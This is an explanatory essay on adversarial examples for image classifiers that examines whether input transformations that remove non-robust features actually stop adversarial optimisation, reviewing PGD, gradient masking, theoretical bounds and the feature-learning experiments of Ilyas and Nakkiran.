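# Do image transformations that remove non-robust features also stop adversarial optimisation, and how to test it

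## Adversarial examples, non-robust features and the claim about transformations

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns a label with a confidence score. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They do well on ordinary pictures, but a small change chosen to mislead them can make them fail. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every number in the picture up or down by 0.007, too little for anyone to see, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

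Many proposed defences blur, compress, crop or add random noise to an image before the classifier receives it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change while keeping the image's subject recognisable. According to a 2019 theory, attacks operate on patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse, so a transformation that destroys those patterns should make the attack fail. Testing whether it does requires a few definitions.

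### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. An attack is *targeted* if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the usual measures of how much an image has changed. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen measure. A budget of 8/255 under L∞ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

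Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because there are so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs, their weights have an average size of m, and every input moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so the total can move a lot even when each shift is tiny. If the same shifts go in random directions, most of the effect cancels, and the total typically moves in proportion to the square root of n, which is about 388 here. A classifier can therefore tolerate a fair amount of random noise and still fail under a fainter, optimised change.

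*Adversarial optimisation* is the search for such a change within the budget. It relies on the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a small move raises the loss. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues took one step along the signs of the gradient. The standard attack today, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes many smaller ones:

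x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than the budget allows back to the nearest allowed value.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated and far more damaging points might exist. Their networks had nothing in front of them to interfere with the gradient. An image transformation can interfere with it, and a PGD run that finds no adversarial example is then much weaker evidence of robustness.

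### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send it inputs and collect the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between them. An *adaptive* attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

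These terms are ambiguous when the defence is a transformation. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a "defense-unaware" attacker, who knows everything about the classifier but does not know that a defence is in place. This attack is white-box with respect to the classifier, but not with respect to the *defended model*, which is the transformation and the classifier together. A paper can therefore truthfully report that its defence withstood white-box attacks even if none of the attackers knew about the transformation.

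Nearly all of a defence's apparent strength can come from testing it only with attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Carlini and Wagner tested a network trained to flag adversarial versions of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the attacks they built without taking the detector into account. When they optimised against the network and its detector together, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

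Defences are usually compared with *adversarial training*. At each step, an attack such as PGD finds a damaging change to each image, and the model learns to give the changed image its correct label. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, training seeks the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x+δ, y), where the maximum is over every change δ within the budget. The measure of success is *robust accuracy*, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, while *clean accuracy* is the share without any attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy against white-box attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reported 61.6% for an adversarially trained model with a budget of 8/255. These figures are modest for a leading method,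 so a transformation that appears to do far better with no special training should raise some suspicion.

### Useful features and robust features

The theory behind the claim comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A *feature* is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over the data it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The furriness of an image could be a feature, and so could some combination of pixels that no language has a word for. They then give two definitions, in which E stands for the average over images and their labels:

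- f is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- f is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above 0, if E[min y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over every allowed change δ.

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label agree in sign, so the first definition requires them to agree on average. The second requires them to agree on average even after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to reduce that agreement as much as possible. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls this second average the feature's robust usefulness. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second test, because the attacker can make it disagree with the label on average.

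An invented example shows how a feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose that images of one class carry a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels 2 brightness levels lighter and 2 levels darker, and images of the other class carry the reverse. One image in ten has the wrong checkerboard. Let f be the signed strength of the pattern divided by 2. Then f is always +1 or −1, and its usefulness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is high. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can add the opposite checkerboard at a strength of 8 levels. This moves f by 8/2 = 4 against the label in every image, so the average drops from 0.8 to −3.2. The accuracy of a classifier that relied on this feature alone would fall from 90% to zero.

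In a coarser pattern, the left half of the picture is 40 levels lighter in one class than it would otherwise be, and the right half is 40 levels darker. The other class has the reverse, again with one exception in ten. This feature also has a usefulness of 0.8. Scaling it means dividing by 40, so the attacker's 8 levels move it by only 0.2. That leaves a usefulness of 0.6, so the feature is robust.

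By definition, whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker may move each pixel by only one level, the checkerboard still has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and counts as robust too.

In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust. Such a classifier will use the checkerboard if it is there. They also built training sets in which only non-robust features could predict the label, and classifiers trained on these sets still learned to label normal photographs. This is the main evidence that real photographs contain patterns of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes of adversarial examples, and they noted that their formal definition is looser than the intuition behind it, since a robust, useful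 feature mixed with a fragile, useless one could in principle qualify as non-robust.

### The claim, in three steps

The case for transformations joins this theory to the practice of filtering images:

1. Adversarial optimisation works by altering non-robust features.
2. The transformation removes those features.
3. The optimiser therefore has nothing to exploit, and the attack fails.

The argument is sound for the two invented patterns. Replacing each block of two by two pixels with its average cancels the checkerboard, whether it was in the original photograph or an attacker added it, but preserves the contrast between left and right. A classifier that receives the blurred image can use only the robust feature, and a change of 8 levels is too small to reverse that feature in any image. The defence reduces clean accuracy only if the checkerboard carried information that the contrast lacked.

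Real classifiers offer no such assurance, and each step can fail while the others hold.

The first fails if attacks exploit something other than predictive patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not carry over to other models and from which a new model cannot learn anything general about the classes. Crawford and colleagues call these *adversarial bugs*, quirks of one trained model with no counterpart in the data. In ordinarily trained classifiers, they found that bugs make up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the budget is small, and that non-robust features predominate as it grows. A transformation may well disrupt bugs too, in which case its success against them would not be evidence for the theory.

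The second step is weaker than it looks because the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't require it to be fine-grained. If the contrast between the left and right halves is reduced from 40 levels to 2, the feature's usefulness is still 0.8, but its robust usefulness falls to −3.2, like the checkerboard's, and a blur doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that neural networks entangle robust and non-robust features. If so, a transformation that removes non-robust features may remove some robust ones too.

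For the third step, suppose that a transformation T removes every non-robust feature on which the original classifier relied. The attacker now faces a different model with its own features, since anything the classifier computes from T(x) is also a function of x. Someone still has to show that those features are robust. If the designers retrain the classifier on transformed images, it may come to rely on faint patterns that it did not use before.

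### Spoiling an old attack and preventing a new one

Discussions of transformations often merge two questions. The first is whether the classifier correctly labels T(x+δ), where δ is a change that an attacker has already found to fool the bare classifier. The second is whether the budget contains any change δ′, perhaps quite unlike δ, for which the classifier mislabels T(x+δ′), and whether an attacker can find it. The three-step claim is about the second question, which concerns the defended model, but much of the evidence that people cite for it addresses the first.

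Whether rounding pixels to whole brightness levels stops an attack depends on how far the attacker may move each pixel. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change to the panda image was applied to 32-bit numbers inside the computer and was too small to alter the 8-bit version that appeared in print. By that account, saving the adversarial panda as an ordinary 8-bit image, which rounds each pixel to a whole level, would have defeated the attack. If every pixel starts on a whole level and may move by less than half a level, rounding is a perfect defence, because T(x+δ) equals T(x) for every allowed change. At a budget of 8/255 it offers no protection, because the attacker can move pixels by whole levels, and rounding leaves those changes intact.

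Rounding can also make attacks fail in a misleading way. Its output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and plain PGD run through it at 8/255 never leaves the starting point, even though many harmful changes exist within the budget. This is a *failed search* caused by *gradient masking*, where gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist. An attack can also fail because of *feature removal*, where no harmful change within the budget survives the transformation, as with rounding when the budget is below half a level. Both kinds of failure produce the same high accuracy in a table of results.

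Proposals for defences have not always distinguished between removing a perturbation and obscuring the gradient used to find one. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) aimed to remove the attacker's change, keep enough of the picture for correct classification, and withstand an adversary with information about the defence. Its reason for optimism about the last aim was that its two strongest transformations are random and have no usable gradient. That is a reason to expect the search to be hard, but it has no bearing on whether harmful changes survive the transformations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) attacked the 2017 transformations while they were in place, substituting an approximate gradient where the true one was useless and averaging over the random draws. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) did separate obscuring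 the gradient from removing the perturbation, and concluded that defences of both kinds had so far left classifiers vulnerable.

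## What theory says a transformation must do to stop an attack

The condition for robustness involves the classifier, the transformation and the budget, and makes no mention of any attack. Take an image x with correct label y, a classifier f and a fixed transformation T. The attacker may submit any image x′ within ε of x. The classifier then receives T(x′), so everything the attacker can put in front of it belongs to the set

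S(x) = { T(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The defended model is robust at x if and only if f returns y for every member of S(x). This assumes that y is still the correct label for every image within the budget, which is false if the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5.

The claim that a transformation removes non-robust features applies to every member of S(x), whereas a failed attack shows only that the optimiser found no harmful member among those it tried. At 8/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture can take up to 17 whole-level values, and a 100-step PGD run tries only 100 of the possible combinations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence.

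A transformation can meet the condition by shrinking S(x), as rounding does when it sends every allowed image to the same point, or by moving S(x) to a region where f is more confident. It can also make matters worse by enlarging small differences between images. For example, pixel values of 100.4 and 100.6 differ by 0.2 of a level, but after rounding they differ by a whole level. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* deliberately uses a transformation that enlarges small differences. The transformation attacks a second, simpler network and passes the resulting image to the classifier. This internal attack may change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for the real attacker, and a slightly different input can produce a very different output. The paper attributes the defence's strength to the difficulty of estimating the transformation's gradient, which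 doesn't establish how many harmful images S(x) still contains.

If T is random, each x′ has many possible outputs. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore defines an averaged classifier, F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where f returns a score for each class and the average is over the random draws. F is deterministic, so the same condition applies, and F must give y the highest score for every x′ within the budget. Testers must estimate F from a finite number of draws, typically 10 to 30 in the literature the paper reviews. *Stochastic Security* calls for enough draws to approximate F accurately before declaring an attack successful, because an image may fool the classifier on a few draws but still get the right answer on average.

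### A linear example

Suppose two numbers describe an image, a for its coarse detail and b for its fine detail, and a classifier computes the score 0.6a + 0.8b. The label is correct when the score is positive. For an attack with an L2 budget of ε, the most damaging change points in the opposite direction to the weights and lowers the score by ε × √(0.6² + 0.8²), which equals ε. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore keeps its correct label under any attack with a budget below 0.5.

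Now let T delete the fine detail by setting b to zero. The attacker can then affect the score only through a, so the worst change lowers it by 0.6ε. If the image's score is still 0.5, the attacker needs a budget of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which is two thirds more than before. The attack is still possible, and it is no harder to find, because the gradient of the defended model, (0.6, 0), is accurate and points along the best change that remains.

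An attacker who doesn't know about T does much worse. Such an attacker changes the image in the old direction, by 0.6ε in coarse detail and 0.8ε in fine detail, and T removes the fine detail. The rest lowers the score by 0.6 × 0.6ε = 0.36ε, so this attack needs a budget of about 1.39. Testing with it alone would suggest that T had nearly tripled the budget an attack needs. At a budget of 1, this attack fails even though a different change well within that budget would succeed.

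The calculation also assumes that the image's score doesn't drop when T deletes its fine detail. Suppose instead that coarse detail contributes 0.3 to the score and fine detail contributes 0.2. T then lowers the score to 0.3, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, the same as without T. With these weights, T makes an image harder to attack only if more than 60% of its score comes from coarse detail. Images below that share become easier to attack.

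To stop the attack at every budget, the model's score could not depend on anything that T keeps and the attacker can change. Here that means a weight of zero on coarse detail, so every image would get the same score. A useful classifier can be robust up to some budget, and the practical question is how much a transformation raises that budget.

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar effect for inputs with many dimensions and an L∞ budget. It assumes that an image of N numbers is *sparse*, meaning that it is a weighted sum of only K of N basis patterns, where K is much smaller than N. The transformation keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. As Goodfellow and colleagues explained, the largest shift an attack can cause in a linear score normally grows in proportion to N. After the transformation,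 only the component of the weights along the K kept patterns matters, and for randomly drawn weights the shift shrinks to roughly K/N of its former size.

According to *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), the K/N estimate applies to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the transformation. If the attacker knows both, the estimate has an extra factor that grows with a power of log N.

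The result depends on two further conditions. First, the attacker's change must be too weak to alter which patterns the transformation keeps. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that this holds if the smallest kept coefficient is more than 2ε times the largest sum of absolute values in any basis pattern. Second, the patterns should be localised when the budget is L∞, because the attacker can then change every pixel by ε. This can shift the coefficient of a one-pixel pattern by ε, but it can shift the coefficient of a pattern with the same Euclidean length, spread evenly over n pixels, by ε√n. An L∞ attacker can therefore shift the coefficients of broad, smooth patterns the most, and these are the patterns a blur preserves. They resist attack only because photographs usually contain a lot of coarse contrast, which the attacker must overcome.

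*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with an attack budget of 0.25 and 2% of the coefficients kept. Clean accuracy was 98.20% without the transformation and 98.59% with it. Under attack, the classifier got every image wrong without the transformation. With it, accuracy was 97.31% against attacks that ignored the transformation and 94.62% against attacks that took it into account. Most of the protection remained even against the informed attacks, so in this case the transformation removed most of what the attacker could use. The conditions were very favourable, with only two digits, a linear classifier and images that a few strokes describe almost completely.

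Deep networks are not linear, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that they behave almost linearly under small changes to the input, because most of their components are linear or switch between a few linear pieces. If so, the arithmetic above applies near each image, with weights that depend on the image.

### Adding the transformation at test time, and retraining with it

A designer can place T in front of a classifier trained on ordinary images, or retrain the classifier on transformed ones. Retraining means choosing the weights θ that minimise the average of L(f(T(x); θ), y) over the training set. Papers often use the same name for both methods, but they produce different classifiers, and the condition on S(x) can hold for one and fail for the other.

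When T is applied only at test time, the classifier's weights are fixed, and T determines which of them the attacker can still use. Clean accuracy usually drops, because the classifier now receives blurred or noisy pictures unlike those it was trained on. Retraining on transformed images recovers much of that accuracy, because the classifier can learn any predictive pattern that survives T, robust or not. Suppose that the images in the linear example also contain a faint coarse pattern that the original classifier ignored. Once T has deleted the fine detail, training may put a weight of 0.8 on this pattern and keep 0.6 on the coarse pattern already in use. The most an attacker with budget ε can change the score is then ε, the same as without T, so a budget of 0.5 is still enough to defeat the classifier on an image with a score of 0.5, even though T deletes all the fine detail.

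Retraining doesn't have to end this way, because the outcome depends on which patterns the data contain. If only robust patterns survive T, as in the invented example with the checkerboard and the left-right contrast, a retrained classifier can learn only those.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found a more general tension between the protection a random transformation gives and the classifier's invariance to it. They call a classifier *invariant* to a transformation T if it gives the same answer with and without T, for every draw of the randomness and every possible input. Putting T in front of such a classifier offers no protection, because the defended model and the undefended one are the same function. Training on transformed images restores clean accuracy but pushes the classifier towards invariance, so this training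 should also weaken the defence.

The argument depends on the phrase "every possible input", so it does not cover a classifier whose answers agree on ordinary photographs but differ on attacked ones, which is what someone who filters images hopes to achieve. Gao and colleagues name this as one way forward for defences. They also prove, in a deliberately simple setting, that robustness strictly falls as invariance rises. Each image is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 that is centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Without the transformation, the classifier chooses a class by the sign of the number. The transformation adds a random amount with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the attacker may shift the number by up to 1. The designer can regain accuracy only by moving the classifier's threshold and then taking a majority vote over many draws.

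The first two columns below come from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. The last column is their product.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack, among images first classified correctly | Correct under attack, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift at test time | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
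| Random shift, threshold moved to suit | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness by the middle column, which rises when the random shift is added and falls back as the designer recovers accuracy. Robustness as measured in the last column never changes. The random shift makes the classifier fail on some images before any attack, and the middle column leaves those images out, though the attack would have succeeded on many of them anyway. With a budget of 0.5 instead of 1, the same formulas show that adding the shift raises the middle figure from 82% to 86% but lowers the share of all images that are correct under attack from 69% to 61%. Above a budget of 1, the random shift helps by both measures because it moves a classifier that is mostly wrong closer to 50% accuracy.

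The theorem covers only one-dimensional data and one kind of transformation, so the evidence that it is relevant to photographs has to come from experiments. Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations in sequence to images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the success rate of attacks at 8/255 that took the transformations into account also rose, to nearly 100%. Because these attacks succeeded on almost every correctly classified image, the result doesn't depend on which images the researchers counted.

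### Proofs that a transformation helps, and limits on how much

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, proved a guarantee that holds for any classifier applied after their transformation. The transformation adds random noise to each pixel, then replaces the pixel's colour with the nearest of a few representative colours. Because of the noise, a clean image x and an attacked image x′ each produce a probability distribution over transformed images. Zhang and Liang measure the difference between these distributions by their KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. By the data processing inequality, processing both in the same way can never increase this divergence, so the classifier can't tell the two images apart any better than the transformed images allow.

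From this they derive a bound on the *margin*, which here means the probability that the classifier gives the correct label minus the probability of the likeliest wrong one:

margin(x′) ≥ margin(x) − √(2·KL)

If the divergence is below half the square of the clean margin, the correct label remains the most likely one under every attack within the L∞ budget, and a majority vote over enough runs will almost certainly find it. For example, a clean margin of 0.8 requires a divergence below 0.32. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system. It is the closest thing in this literature to a proof of feature removal, because the noise and discretisation erase so much of the attacker's change that no classifier could react to what is left.

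The condition is also hard to satisfy. For noise alone, the bound on the divergence is d·ε²/(2σ²), where d is the number of values in the image, ε the most the attacker can change each value, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the divergence must be below 0.5, and σ must be more than ε√d. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and an ε of 8 levels, σ must be above about 3,100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and no classifier would keep any margin under that much noise. Discretisation is meant to lower the divergence so that less noise is needed. If a pixel lies close to one representative colour, it ends up as that colour with or without the attacker's shift, and it adds almost nothing to the divergence. Zhang and Liang found many such pixels in handwritten digits and photographs. Their bound also includes a term for the choice of colours, since the transformation takes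 them from the image and the attacker can influence them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may still be safe. Randomised smoothing, a related method that also votes over noisy copies, has its own guarantee.

Other theorems limit what any transformation can achieve. The defended model f(T(x)) is a function from images to labels, so a bound on all classifiers applies to it too. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives upper bounds on the robustness of every classification function, assuming that a smooth generative model produces the data. Under the same assumption, it proves that some perturbations transfer between different classifiers that rarely make mistakes. This gives some reason to expect that a perturbation built against the undefended classifier will occasionally also work on an accurate defended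 one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives a minimum error rate that every classifier must have under attack.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard showed in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) that if the classes in a task are hard to distinguish, in a sense they define precisely, no linear or quadratic classifier is robust, even if it is accurate. Blurring is a linear operation, so a linear classifier applied to blurred images is still linear and the limit still applies. On data of the kind they assume, these bounds rule out a transformation that makes every attack fail, although a transformation could still improve a poor classifier.

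Newer proofs address related problems. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a lower bound on *probabilistic robustness*, a model's resistance to perturbations drawn at random from a stated distribution around the image. This is weaker than robustness on all of S(x), which also covers the rare perturbations that an optimiser finds. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a classifier that works on the internal features of a pretrained network, with guarantees that depend on those features forming roughly bell-shaped clusters. In the form f(T(x)), the pretrained network is T and the classifier is f. A guarantee in feature space can protect the original images only if there is also a limit on how far a change of ε in the image can move the features.

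### Why an attack on a transformed image may fail

When an attack on a defended model fails, at least seven explanations are available:

- *Feature removal.* The patterns that the attack relied on no longer reach the classifier, and no harmful change within the budget survives the transformation.
- *Attenuation.* The patterns still reach the classifier, but the transformation shrinks the attacker's effect on them. The attack fails at the tested budget and succeeds at a larger one, as when the price rose from 0.5 to 0.83 in the linear example.
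- *Missing or wrong gradients.* The transformation contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The optimiser then stands still or moves in a poor direction.
- *Noisy gradients.* A random transformation gives the optimiser a different gradient at every draw. A step that helps against one draw may do nothing against the next, and the search makes little progress unless it averages over enough of them.
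- *Mismatch.* The attacker optimised against the bare classifier and spent part of the budget on changes that the transformation discards. A different change of the same size might have worked.
- *Too little search.* The gradients are sound, but the attack stopped too early, took steps of the wrong size or pursued a badly chosen objective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) lists among its lessons that subtle differences in implementation can separate an attack that works from one that doesn't.
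- *Counting.* The transformation causes errors on clean images, and the evaluation leaves those images out. The success rate of the attack falls although no more images than before come through it correctly classified.

Feature removal and attenuation both make the model truly robust at the tested budget. With the next four, S(x) may contain harmful images that the attack missed.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes real robustness from gradient masking geometrically. A robust model has its decision boundary, where the answer changes, further from the image. In a masked model, the boundary can stay where it was while the gradient points elsewhere. Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images and rose to 88.5% under a one-step attack at the same budget, but PGD reduced it to zero.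 This network had no transformation in front of it and acquired its misleading gradients in training, so a classifier retrained behind a smooth and harmless-looking T could in principle do the same.

A transformation can hinder an attack in several ways at once. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, shrinks the part of the attacker's change that it keeps, and contains a rounding step that blocks the gradient. An attacker who doesn't know about the compression will also waste part of the perturbation budget on changes it removes. Even a proof that no harmful change survives would not show whether the transformation had removed predictive patterns or adversarial bugs.

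## Training experiments that isolate non-robust features

Training a new classifier on the attacked images can show whether an attack altered predictive patterns or exploited bugs. If the attacker's changes carry real information about the classes, the new classifier can learn from them to label ordinary photographs, but it can't if the changes only exploit quirks of the old classifier. Ilyas and colleagues based their case for non-robust features on experiments of this kind, mostly with CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

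### A training set limited to robust features

Their first experiment tries to take the non-robust features out of the training data. In these experiments a feature is one output of the network's penultimate layer, which supplies the numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. An adversarially trained network should rely mostly on robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues used one as a guide:

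1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Take a training image, say a photograph of a dog, and record the network's features for it.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
4. Change this second image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until the network's features for it nearly match those of the dog.
5. Label the result "dog", and repeat for every image in the training set.

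The second image comes from a random class, so its original content has no systematic relation to the new label. Only the features that the robust network uses should predict the label in the new set, if the optimisation does not change other features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption.

They then trained a new network on these images, with no attacks during training, and tested it on unmodified photographs. As a control, they built a second set of images using an ordinary network as the guide.

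| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row suggests that changing only the data can make ordinary training produce a partly robust classifier. This is encouraging for attempts to remove non-robust features, but the procedure differs greatly from an image filter because it requires an already robust network and alters only the training images, not the test images.

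The new classifier is also much less robust than the network used to construct its training images. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the gap to overfitting and part to the difference between constructed and real images. With a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the constructed training images, 62.49% on new images constructed the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

### Mislabelled images that teach the right labels

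The second experiment instead leaves only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and chose a target class for each training image. They ran 100 steps of PGD on each image, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the classifier assign it to the target class, then labelled the changed image with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because the only thing connecting a picture of a dog with the label "frog" is a change too faint to notice.

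The training set has two versions. In the random-label set, each image is assigned a target class at random, so a dog's visible shape carries almost no information about the label. In the shifted-label set, every image gets the label of the next class in the list, so all dogs are labelled as frogs. Visible shape is misleading in this set, because a classifier can fit the data well by learning what dogs look like and calling them frogs, but it will then misclassify real dogs.

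New classifiers trained on these sets did far better than chance on real photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the random-label set gave 63.3% accuracy and the shifted-label set 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the two CIFAR-10 sets by attacking an adversarially trained classifier instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% and 5.8%. The effect therefore depends on attacking a classifier that uses non-robust features.

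These results are good evidence that PGD attacks on an ordinary classifier add at least some patterns that predict the target class in real photographs. This is the first step in the case for transformations. The experiments don't show that blurring or compression would remove these patterns, but researchers could test this by transforming the mislabelled images before training on them.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the attacks might also add faint traces of robust features. He calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the random-label set. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that leakage occurs and explained why the shifted labels control for it. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels,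 the feature's average agreement with the label starts at zero and the attack raises it to 0.1, which a new classifier can exploit. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, so a classifier that relied on the feature would still misclassify correctly labelled images. The lower accuracy with shifted labels, 43.7%, is therefore the stronger evidence.

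Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different doubt. He trained a model on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered images, and it also generalised to the original test set. He concluded that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the two experiments are related, and said that both pass useful features from one model to another. For example, if a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new model trained on that mistake learns that green suggests frogs. The shifted labels again make the case stronger, because the original class determines each label before the attack begins. Without the attacker's changes, a new classifier would learn the shifted labels, so the information that corrects them must come from those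 changes.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with adversarial examples that he had designed to contain no such information. Where PGD lowers the loss of the attacked classifier f on the target class t, his attack lowers the sum

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

in which the fᵢ are ten more classifiers, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and y is the true class. The search looks for a change that fools f and leaves the other ten with the right answer.

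Such changes were easy to find. With a budget of 8/255, 98.6% of Nakkiran's attacks fooled f, but only 0.8% caused a newly trained classifier to make the same mistake. For ordinary PGD, these figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. A classifier trained on his examples with shifted labels scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples. The first classifier scored 75.9% when he shifted the test labels too, so it had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes.

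Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no non-robust features. His synthetic task was to tell white images (pixel value +1) from black ones (−1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and the wrong label on one image in ten. A simple linear classifier can withstand any L∞ change of up to 0.9 on this task. A standard network trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after a single pass through the data. But after it had been trained until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on nearly every test image.

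In this task, a transformation could stop the attack even though there are no non-robust features to remove. Replacing every image with its average brightness and retraining the network would probably do so, because images of the same colour would become almost identical and the network would struggle to memorise the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that Nakkiran's result did not contradict their thesis that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as some of them come from useful features. They also took the result as further support for a link between transfer and features, since examples that don't fool other models are also useless for training them.

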